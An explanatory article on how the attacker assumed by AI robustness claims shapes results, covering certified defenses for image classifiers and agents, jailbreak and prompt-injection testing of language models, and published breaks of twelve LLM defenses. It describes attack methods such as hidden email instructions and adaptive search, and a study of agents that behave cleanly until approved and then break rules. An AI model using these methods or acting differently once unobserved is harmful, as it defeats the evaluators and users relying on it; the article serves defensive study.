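# Who decides how strong an attacker AI defenses are tested against

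## What a robustness claim assumes about the attacker

In AI security, robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone tries to make it fail. Research began with simple programs such as spam filters and now covers image classifiers, chatbots and agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web or sending email. Developers usually report robustness as the percentage of attacks that failed or the percentage that got through. Either figure depends on a threat model, which is the set of stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, budget and freedom to adapt, so two systems with the same percentage can be very different if they were tested under different threat models.

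Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published two similar-sounding figures, both implying that roughly 99 attacks in 100 fail. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter on the model Claude Fable 5 blocks an attack technique, which Amazon researchers had found, in over 99% of cases. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had reported that attacks on its browser extension, running the model Opus 4.5, succeeded 1.4% of the time.

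The attackers have little in common, though. The Fable 5 figure comes from testing one known technique, which got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained the filter to stop the behavior that the Amazon researchers had reported, and the figure doesn't show how the filter would perform against a new technique. The browser figure comes from an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques, with 100 attempts in each test environment. It is the share of attempts that succeeded. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance on each would give someone with 100 attempts about a three-in-four chance of at least one success. The two numbers don't show which system is harder to attack, because that comparison would require running the same attackers against both.

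*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) came closer to a controlled comparison, using the same 7,826 harmful requests and the same panel of five AI judges for each kind of attack. Against the model Opus 4.8, fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts. A tree search, in which a second AI model kept rewriting the prompt in light of the replies, succeeded in 8.52%. A developer could truthfully advertise 99.8% or 91.5% resistance, depending on which attack it reported. The fifty-fold gap may overstate the difference, because Franco counted each of six disguises per request as an attempt but a whole tree search as only one. Tree search broke 667 requests and the fixed disguises broke at most 80, so the gap counted by requests is at least eightfold.

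### The parts of a threat model

A threat model has five parts, and a test also needs a rule for what counts as success. The examples below are typical of each kind of system.

| | Image classifier | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make a stop sign register as a speed limit sign | Obtain working malware | Make an email assistant forward confidential messages |
| Knowledge | The model's full design | Nothing beyond public documentation | The published description of the defense |
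| Access | The image file, or the sign itself | An ordinary user account | A web page or email that the agent will read |
| Budget | A change of at most 8/255 to each pixel | Twelve rewrites of a prompt | 100 attempts per test environment |
| Adaptivity | Recalculates the change for each new defense | Rewords the request after a refusal | Rewrites the planted text to get past a known filter |
| Success rule | The label changes | Four of five judges rate the answer harmful | The message leaves the mailbox |

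The attacker's goal determines which failures matter. NIST (2025), the US government's standards agency, sorts goals into disrupting a service, making it malfunction, extracting private information and, for generative models, enabling misuse. Users enable misuse with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. A safeguard is any measure that stops a deployed model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or adding a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens conversations.

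In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, aiming to turn the model against its user. Anthropic gives the example of an email that looks like a vendor's inquiry but contains white-on-white text telling an assistant to forward every message containing the word "confidential". NIST explains that these attacks work because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. NIST calls them indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, which overlaps with jailbreaking, the user types the overriding instructions.

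Some tests set the attacker a much harder goal than one harmful answer. They ask for a universal jailbreak, a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though testers set different thresholds for it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counts any prompt, script or harness that lets a user interact with a model as if it had no safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for jailbreaks that consistently get past safeguards across a wide variety of harmful queries. Tests with different goals can produce results that seem to conflict. In Anthropic's bug bounty, a program that invites outsiders to find flaws, over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, yet Franco collected 620 harmful answers from the same model.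 These results are compatible because the bounty hunters wanted one method that would work across a whole domain, while Franco counted single answers, only six of which concerned cybersecurity.

An attacker's knowledge of a defense is separate from their access to the model. Someone may have read the paper describing a defense and still have only an ordinary user account. In the usual terminology, a white-box attacker sees the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers that training produces), while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also divides black-box access by whether the attacker receives the probabilities behind each answer or, like Franco's attacker, only the finished text.

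Anyone can download, modify and run the weights of an open-weight model, so an attacker can inspect its internals and retrain it until it stops refusing. A claim about refusals that assumes the attacker has only a user account is therefore almost no evidence of whether the same model will refuse once its weights are public.

The attacker's budget may be a size of change, a number of queries, a length of time, computing power or money. For image classifiers, researchers settled on a convenient limit on the size of the change. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, cite a maximum of 8/255 per pixel, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Text has no equivalent limit. Any string of words might draw out a harmful answer, so researchers almost always leave the inputs unbounded and, if they limit anything, limit effort. Nasr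 and colleagues report that one common automated method uses about 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to write a suffix of 20 tokens, or word fragments. The testers' own finances can also set the limit unintentionally. Franco abandoned one attack method against the newer model Fable 5.1 because of its cost, so the published figures for that model omit whatever a better-funded attacker would have found with it.

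Of the terms that describe an attacker, "adaptive" is used most loosely. In a static attack, the attacker writes the input in advance and does not adjust it to the target's responses. An adaptive attacker, strictly speaking, knows the defense and changes the attack in response to it. Franco calls the tree search adaptive because it reacts to refusals. Nasr and colleagues give the same method, run off the shelf on a modest computing budget, as an example of testing that is not adaptive, because nobody has tailored it to the defense being tested. Anthropic also applies the word to its browser attacker, which draws on techniques already known to work. The meaning of a claim of robustness to adaptive attacks therefore depends on what the attacker adapted to.

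### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of harmful goals, that succeed under stated conditions. The arithmetic is trivial:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attacks attempted × 100%

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats the attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, which depends on a concept of success and on a threat model that specifies a distribution over attacks, D. Let s(a) be 1 if attack a succeeds and 0 if it fails. The measured rate estimates the average of s(a) over attacks drawn from D. If two testers use a different D or a different s, they are estimating different quantities, and more sampling will not resolve the difference.

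With image classifiers, s is easy to determine because the label either changed or did not. With chatbots, someone must judge whether an answer is harmful, and how strictly they judge can matter as much as the attack. Franco pooled the tree search with a simpler attack that rephrases a request persuasively once, without feedback. The success rate against Opus 4.8 was 10.39% if one judge out of five was enough to confirm a success, 5.76% if four were required, and 1.37% if all five were. Opus 4.8 also looked weaker than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough, but stronger when three or more were required.

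Some of the disagreement comes from answers that are hard to classify. Franco found replies that opened with a refusal and then gave the requested content anyway, for instance as a list of manipulation tactics "to recognise". A judge that reads only the opening would count the attack as a failure. Rando and colleagues point to the worse problem that a developer could build the judge into the defense, discard every answer it flags, and so guarantee a perfect score.

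### Three things called certification

People use "certification" to mean a mathematical proof, a test result, or approval by an official or accredited body. Each assumes a particular attacker, but readers can identify that attacker more easily in some cases than in others.

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated bound changes the model's output. For an image classifier, it might prove that no alteration of a given photograph below a certain size can change its label. NIST lists two routes to such guarantees: randomized smoothing, which evaluates the model's predictions under added noise, and formal verification, which applies logical methods to the model's output. The bound makes the assumption about the attacker explicit. The proof needs no further assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, computing power or adaptivity, because it covers every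 attack within the bound. But it does not establish that real attackers will stay within the bound. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers by putting black and white stickers on the signs, which changes a few pixels a lot rather than all of them slightly. Rando and colleagues therefore treat resistance to small bounded changes as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. They see little hope of comparable foundations for chatbots, where neither the harm nor the space of attacks has a formal definition.

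A test result shows only that particular attackers tried and failed. The original document may state what the test assumed about them. For example, Anthropic reports that in one outside partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The attacker in that test sends one message and uses published techniques, but a summary shortened to "zero harmful requests" omits those details. Nasr and colleagues showed how much the choice of attack can matter when they retested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defenses against prompt injection that add cues to the prompt to keep a model on the user's task. A benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the researchers' own adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

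A robustness claim also assumes a particular setting. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. According to VentureBeat, the earlier Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment but often failed in a graphical interface.

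In a certification scheme, an official or private body examines a product against set requirements and vouches for it. Schemes for conventional security products often grade attacks by attack potential, a score for the effort and skill an attack needs, so the grade indicates the assumed attacker. A buyer who sees only the label may never learn the grade. Less formal endorsements may not specify an attacker at all. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of the Amazon technique, then lifted them 18 days later. Anthropic announced that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The announcement leaves out how long the researchers tried, what access they had, and what they would have counted as a failure, so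 although the judgment comes from a competent body, a reader cannot tell which attackers the safeguards would stop.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent, and describes naming the assumptions and the threat actors as also valuable. A threat actor is a kind of person or group that a defense is meant to stop, such as a novice, a criminal group or a state.

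### The two open questions

A developer who follows that advice still has to pick an attacker, and researchers disagree on how strong that attacker should be. Some want a mathematical bound, some want an attacker who knows the defense and has ample resources, and some want an attacker the system is likely to face in practice. Others want testers to publish the resources an attack requires and let others decide whether that is enough.

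Nor is there agreement on who should make the choice: the developers themselves, outside testers, regulators, or the standards bodies that write certification schemes.

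## The view that the attacker should be a mathematical bound

When an attack fails, the defense may be strong or the attacker may have missed something. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attackers later broke many image-classifier defenses that had looked sound when first proposed. Testing cannot rule out every attack, so some researchers prefer a certificate, which establishes that no attack within its bound works, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

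A model's robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly under every permitted change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that an attack can only give an upper bound on this share, since a better attack might find more failures. A certificate proves a lower bound, which no future attack can reduce. This bound is often far below the true value, which is why Croce and colleagues left certificates out of their benchmark.

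### How randomized smoothing works

In 2019 randomized smoothing was the only method that could certify classifiers of full-size photographs. It works with any classifier because it doesn't require analyzing the inside of the neural network. The method builds a second classifier around the original. Given an image, the second classifier makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel value, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, so a larger σ makes the copies grainier.

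Suppose the original classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies "cat". An attacker now shifts the image by a Euclidean distance d, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The noisy copies of the shifted image scatter around a new center, but they overlap with the old ones, so the share of cats can't collapse at once. Cohen and colleagues worked out the fastest it can fall. Of all classifiers that label a share p of the original copies "cat", the worst has a flat boundary lying square across the attacker's path, and even that one labels this share of the new copies "cat":

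Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. With two classes, "cat" wins as long as its share stays above one half, which holds for every d smaller than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

The same formula is safe with more classes, because a label with over half the votes beats all its rivals combined.

Suppose σ = 0.5, p = 0.99, and each number in the image is between 0 and 1. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16. If an attacker moves the image by 0.5, at least 91% of the noisy copies will still be classified as "cat". At 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, so the certificate doesn't cover larger changes.

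Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p, accepting at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. The sample size also limits the radius, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example, even if all 100,000 copies agree.

The certificate also assumes an attacker who wants a wrong label. In everyday use, the smoothed classifier draws fewer copies and abstains when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay inside the certified radius and push the vote towards a tie, making the classifier abstain often. That may be enough for someone who only wants to stop a camera from recognizing anything.

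Larger radii need more noise, and noise hides the picture. Cohen and colleagues measured the cost on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius R | Correct and certified to that radius | Correct on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

All four rows are valid results for the same method. Whoever picks the radius picks the headline figure.

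### One certificate, two attackers

Researchers usually test small-image classifiers against a different attacker, who may change every number by up to 8/255. The standard test set is CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. An attacker who uses the full allowance everywhere moves the image by a Euclidean distance of

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74

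That is well beyond 1.16, so the certificate in the worked example does not cover this attacker. The attack might still fail, but the proof does not guarantee it. To extend the guarantee to this attacker at the same noise level, the original classifier would have to recognize the cat in about 99.975% of the noisy copies, or make roughly one error in 4,000 instead of one in 100. Raising σ to 0.75 would also work if the classifier still recognized the cat in 99% of the copies, which would be much grainier.

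The certificate also covers some changes that the 8/255 rule forbids. Changing a single color value from 0 to 1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of only 1.0, which is within the certificate, but it is about 32 times the change the rule permits. Cohen and colleagues proved that if all that is known about the original classifier is how it votes under Gaussian noise, the provable region is exactly a Euclidean ball, so the choice of noise determines the shape of the set of attacks that the certificate covers.

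Croce and colleagues keep a second CIFAR-10 ranking for attackers who can change an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. A certified radius of 1.16 is more than enough against that attacker, so the same certificate is sufficient under this rule but not under the benchmark's other one. For ImageNet, they limit the change to each value in the image to 4/255, which on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels allows a Euclidean distance of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table above.

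### How 8/255 became the convention

The number gained much of its standing from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The group, based at MIT, argued that researchers should specify which attacks a model must resist before trying to build it. They wanted the permitted changes to reflect what people see as similar, and they adopted the per-value limit that others had recently studied. For CIFAR-10, they set it at 8 on the 255-step scale. The paper's main text doesn't explain why they chose 8. They described better measures of similarity as an important direction for future research.

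They had no certificate either. They trained their models on the worst changes a gradient-following search could find within the limit, and conjectured that other attacks using the same kind of information would do little better. Their CIFAR-10 model labeled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. They also invited outsiders to break the models. Croce and colleagues report that by 2020, trying new attacks on these models had become common practice.

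For MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They observe that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly gray, so no classifier could identify the digits. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes attempts to retrain the digit model at limits from 0.1 to 1.0. Training failed above 0.3, so the customary limit was also about the largest the method could handle. The paper attributes the failure to changes of that size being plainly visible.

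In 2020 Croce and colleagues made 8/255 the fixed budget for their public ranking, which soon held over 120 evaluations. They say they used thresholds "established in the literature", which earlier researchers had chosen so that the true label should stay the same. They also criticize an earlier benchmark for testing models against attackers the models hadn't been trained to resist. Matching the test to the training is fair to developers, but it makes the convention hard to change, because developers have a reason to train against whatever budget the ranking uses, which in turn gives the ranking's maintainers a reason to keep it.

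The fixed number made progress measurable. In the 2021 version of the ranking, the leading model kept 66.56% accuracy at the limit where Mądry and colleagues' model had kept 45.8%. But one group of researchers adopted the number from another as a common yardstick, and neither group derived it from how an actual attacker behaves.

### Poisoned data and the division of a budget

Certificates now extend beyond altered photographs. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes smoothing to attackers who change the labels in training data. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025), Lai, Xue and colleagues consider classifiers that learn a new task from very few examples, typically ten for each of five classes. Their attacker knows everything about the model and may replace up to T of those examples with anything.

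For each class, the classifier measures how far a new image lies from each of the ten examples, drops the four largest and four smallest distances and adds up the rest. It does the same with the distances between the examples and a text description of the class. Because the extremes are discarded, an attacker who controls T examples can shift the remaining distances only by a limited amount. Lai and colleagues can therefore calculate the worst score the attacker could cause for the predicted class and the best for every rival. They certify the label if the predicted class still wins however the attacker divides the T examples between the classes.

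They then considered an attacker who wants the model to mislabel many test images at once. A per-sample certificate gives the attacker a new budget for each image, as if they could poison four examples to spoil one label and a different four to spoil the next. But the model has only one set of examples, so the attacker has to choose once which to poison. A collective certificate accounts for this by finding the single division of the budget that puts the most test images at risk.

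Lai and colleagues compared the per-sample and collective certificates, using the same classifier for both. With four poisoned examples, 71% of test images on Tiered-ImageNet, a set of photographs, were both correctly classified and certified with the per-sample certificate, and 85% with the collective one. On Cora, a network of research papers to sort by subject, the shares were 24% and 41%. The comparison used a single random draw of examples per dataset, so the exact gaps may vary. With five poisoned examples, all of these shares dropped to zero.

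The higher figure, 85%, comes from a collective certificate, which limits how many labels an attacker can spoil but doesn't identify which ones are safe. A hospital concerned with its overall error rate could use that figure, but a patient who fears that someone will target their specific scan needs the 71%.

Lai and colleagues also tested their defense against an attacker who can make only small changes to each poisoned image, within a Euclidean distance of 0.1. Using smoothing with an extra step to remove the noise, they certified 48% of Tiered-ImageNet labels against seven poisoned examples. Every earlier method certified none, but against an attacker who can replace the images outright, so the comparison favors the new method. Against three poisoned examples, their basic method certified 92% with no limit on the changes, while the smoothed version certified only 74% with the limit.

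### An agent's certificate at the edge of its budget

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) certifies agents' decisions using a gate between a tool's reply and the agent's next action. Suppose a tool returns a risk score of 0.46, labeled as coming from a credit check, and the agent proposes to approve a payment. The policy permits approval up to 0.60 after a credit check but only up to 0.52 after a sanctions screening. The gate allows for one wrong source label and an error of up to 0.10 in the score. The payment would still be permitted if only the score were wrong (a credit-check score of 0.56) or only the label (a sanctions score of 0.46), but not if both were (a sanctions score of 0.56). Checking the two kinds of error separately would miss this. CAGE checks every combination within these limits and sends the payment to a human.

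This budget comes from measurement, unlike 8/255. Delattre and colleagues injected faults into tool records, 4,000 of each kind. The faults they meant the budget to cover changed at most one label, and the 95th percentile of the numerical errors after routine validation was between 0.079 and 0.095. They therefore set the limit at 0.10. Two other kinds of fault, including mixed-up database fields, regularly exceeded that limit, and they left those to the validation software.

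In their tests, an ideal version of the certificate produced no unsafe approvals when errors stayed within the budget. At a numerical error of 0.11, just outside the budget, 4.6% of approvals in the finance setting and 8.3% in the server-monitoring setting were unsafe. At 0.50, nearly all approvals were unsafe. With the numerical error back at 0.10 but a second wrong label, 12.6% of approvals in finance and 29.7% in server monitoring were unsafe.

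Records can drift past the bound without an attacker, because they go out of date. In real card-payment data, about one score in twenty had drifted by 0.10 or more after roughly ten seconds. As Delattre and colleagues raised the permitted age of a record from one minute to 120 days, unsafe approvals across the whole system rose from 1.8% to 7.1%, while the rate inside the bound stayed at zero. A vendor could truthfully advertise the zero rate even as the overall rate rose. The certificate also doesn't cover prompt injection, chains of several actions, or compromised tools that invent their replies. When the researchers supplied invented scores far from the truth, the gate approved every one.

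### An attacker who waits

An evaluation can also be valid for only a limited time. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) examines statistical approval, in which an evaluator watches a system perform a series of tasks and approves it once there is enough evidence that failures are rarer than a set rate. This is a weaker guarantee than a proof about every input, but it too depends on stated conditions, and an attacker can wait until they no longer hold.

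Singh's attacker does nothing until the approval arrives. The result needs the attacker to see the approval before acting and to keep access afterwards, and it needs the evaluator to stop checking and be unable to withdraw the approval. While the attacker is inactive, the system must also look exactly like an unattacked one. An evaluator who approves clean systems will then approve this one just as often. The expected number of extra failures after approval is at least

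H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

where H is the number of unwatched tasks, v the failure rate under attack, p the rate without an attack and 1 − γ the minimum chance that the evaluator approves a clean system. With the rates Singh uses for illustration (v = 0.9 and p = 0.225), 40 unwatched tasks and a 95% chance of approval, that makes about 26 extra failures.

The formula does not include how strict the test is. Singh calculates that ruling out a one-percentage-point rise above a 45% failure rate would take about 22,942 trials, while the evaluator had planned 40. An evaluator who ran all 22,942 and still approved clean systems 95% of the time would face the same minimum. The evaluator could avoid that minimum by approving nothing, but would then have no system to use.

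To test this, Singh took 48 simulated banking agents that had all passed an evaluation and continued each one twice, with and without an attack. The attacked versions broke security rules 96 times in 192 tasks, while the unattacked versions broke none in 191. Monitoring agents after approval, with the power to revoke it, helped. A monitor that permanently shut an agent down once evidence of excess failures had built up cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. It raised no alarm in 48 unattacked runs. Much of the gain came from stopping work, since the agents carried out only about 12 of the 24 tasks on average. Per task carried out, violations fell from 0.50 to about 0.31.

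### Whether attackers respect the bound

The main objection to this approach is that researchers choose a bound because they can prove something about it, not because attackers stay within it. For example, Cohen and colleagues certified Euclidean balls because Gaussian noise yields them, and the limit for handwritten digits was close to the point where training stopped working. Critics who want tests to reflect real attackers add that few attackers would limit themselves to tiny changes. An attacker may lose nothing by exceeding the bound, and failures can begin immediately beyond it, as the jump from 0.10 to 0.11 in CAGE shows.

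Supporters can reply that a buyer can at least check a stated bound, and has nothing comparable to check when told only that skilled testers failed to break a system. By comparing 1.16 with 1.74, the buyer learns that the certificate won't cover the attacker they have in mind, before anyone attacks the system. A single reliable counterexample inside the bound would show that the proof or the software was wrong.

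This reply is sound, but it addresses only whether the claim is true, not whether it is relevant. Its relevance depends largely on who controls the input. The operator of an image classifier doesn't have the original picture for comparison, so they can't tell whether someone changed the values by 8/255 or by 80/255. The operator of an agent can reject a record with a bad signature or an old timestamp, and Delattre and colleagues rely on such checks to keep attackers within their budget. Someone who trains a classifier on ten examples per class, fifty in total, and takes at most four from strangers also has a good reason to assume T = 4. In the last two cases, the bound describes a rule that the operator enforces, and an attacker has to break that rule to exceed the bound.

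## The view that the attacker should know the defense and have ample resources

Most AI systems come without a certificate, and the operator of a chatbot can't stop people from typing whatever they like into it. Developers of such systems have to rely on testing. Researchers who have spent years breaking published defenses argue that these tests should assume a well-informed and well-funded attacker. Their argument has three premises:

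1. Attackers will eventually learn how a defense works.
2. They will then change their attacks to get around it.
3. A defense that a few days of computing can break is not secure.

The idea that designs leak comes from military cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key, a short piece of information, has to stay secret, because an army can change a leaked key more easily than it can replace a system that relied on a secret design. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and the mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system".

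The claim that attackers adapt explains why Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, specify that testers build an adaptive attack only after the developers have finished the defense. If the developers then change the defense, the testers need a new attack. Withstanding old attacks isn't enough, because a defense must also withstand attacks that nobody has tried yet.

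Athalye and colleagues consider two defenses that fail equally often to be equally robust, even if, for example, finding a failure takes one second against one and ten seconds against the other. Nasr and colleagues make an exception for defenses that would take more computing to break than current technology can supply, as good ciphers do, but not for one that a cluster of commodity processors can defeat in 24 hours. The premise about computing power is the easiest of the three to dispute, since a day on a cluster may deter some attackers.

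This view still limits the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the threat model an integral part of a defense, because without one a claim of robustness is usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

### How the image defenses failed

Testing against strong attackers became accepted in the field because such attackers repeatedly overturned published results. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting altered images. The following year Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. None had a mathematical proof of robustness, and all claimed to resist an attacker who could see everything inside the model.

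The standard attack on an image classifier follows the gradient, a calculation of how each small change to the image would affect the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defenses made the gradient missing, random or numerically useless. The standard attack failed against them, and their developers took that as a sign of robustness, but images that would fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues found ways to attack without a usable gradient and broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They stayed within the limits each defense's developers had set.

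| Defense | Images | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

Adversarial training, in the last row, is Mądry and colleagues' method of training on worst-case changes. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims Mądry and colleagues made about it. Combining it with thermometer encoding, which changes how the classifier represents colors, made adversarial training less effective.

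The developers of random resizing had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out, and the classifier got every image wrong. This supports the premise about computing power, because the developers had wrongly assumed that any attacker would face the same limits as their own attack.

Some developers had claimed only that their defenses were secure against an attacker who didn't know the defense was there. Athalye and Carlini (2018) replied in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that such security "is not useful". Carlini had helped define that attacker a year earlier, as an extremely weak opponent. Many earlier defenses already stopped it, though some failed to.

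Developers responded to these failures by testing more carefully. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defenses that their developers had tested adaptively rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team, which included Mądry, still got past each of 13 recent defenses from leading conferences, cutting its accuracy well below what its developers had claimed. When told of the results, all but one group of developers acknowledged that the attacks worked.

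The developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the developers' own and used only well-known tools. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defenses. They chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. It does show that peer review and a section headed "adaptive attacks" were not enough to establish robustness.

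Image defenses have not improved much since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still holds up under adaptive testing but is harder to use on larger models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

### Twelve defenses for language models

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and several other organizations argued that researchers working on language models had forgotten these lessons. They wrote that developers of defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection were mostly testing against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose automated attacks run on a small budget.

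The researchers chose 12 defenses and considered three levels of access: white-box, black-box with probabilities, and black-box with only the finished text. They used four families of attack. The first follows gradients. The second uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model by rewarding its successes. The third is a search in which a language model repeatedly revises the most promising attempts. The fourth relies on human attackers, over 500 of whom took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work.

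| How the defense works | Defense | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds cues or instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Adds a filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
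| | MELON | 95% |

The developers of most of these defenses had originally reported success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's had reported 2%, for instance.

The jump mentioned earlier, from as low as 1% to above 95% for the two prompting defenses, needs some unpacking. Nasr and colleagues tested each of them on four models, and the figures for Spotlighting show how much depended on the model underneath:

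| Model | Fixed attack: no defense | Fixed attack: Spotlighting | Search attack: no defense | Search attack: Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama whose developers had already trained it to resist prompt injection, so little of that result is due to Spotlighting. GPT-5 Mini also resisted attacks better than the remaining models, with the search succeeding between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defense. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break it too, but they didn't test this.

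The search needed less effort than "ample resources" suggests. It had at most 800 queries per task, and when it succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defense. Knowing the defense wasn't always essential. MELON depends on a hidden prompt, and the search beat it 76% of the time on Llama without being told anything about the defense, compared with 95% when the attacker knew the paper and the code. The human competitors didn't know that the systems might have defenses. So even someone who rejects the strong attacker as unrealistic and assumes a much weaker one would have to conclude that most of these defenses fail.

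The human results depend heavily on how successes are counted. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison treats hundreds of people as a single attacker and gives the search only one run. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search outperformed the other two. On every model, at most 2.4% of human submissions against MELON succeeded.

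Nasr and colleagues also left out one kind of defense, in which an agent plans all its actions before it reads any outside material. In most of their scenarios, the attack would have been certain to fail against this defense, because planted text can't change a plan the agent has already made. They note that this design suits only some tasks and makes agents less useful. Still, because they left it out, their result of 12 failures out of 12 covers only defenses that try to recognize or resist malicious text.

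### Degrees of adaptivity

Two papers from November 2026 cite these results, but each allows its own adaptive attacker only ten tries.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that browse the web on a user's behalf. The attacker controls a pop-up on a page and wants the agent to download a file, sign in or grant a permission. The attacker knows what the defense examines and how it decides, but can't see its weights. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) assumes the attacker knows less. This attacker is an ordinary user who doesn't know which defense is in place and learns about it only from the replies.

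| Test | Knowledge of the defense | Tries | Success, fixed attack | Success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, MELON on Llama | Paper and code | up to 800 | 23% | 95% |
| Zhang and colleagues, SnapGuard on a browser agent | Inputs and decision rules | up to 10 | 15.9% | 80.6% |
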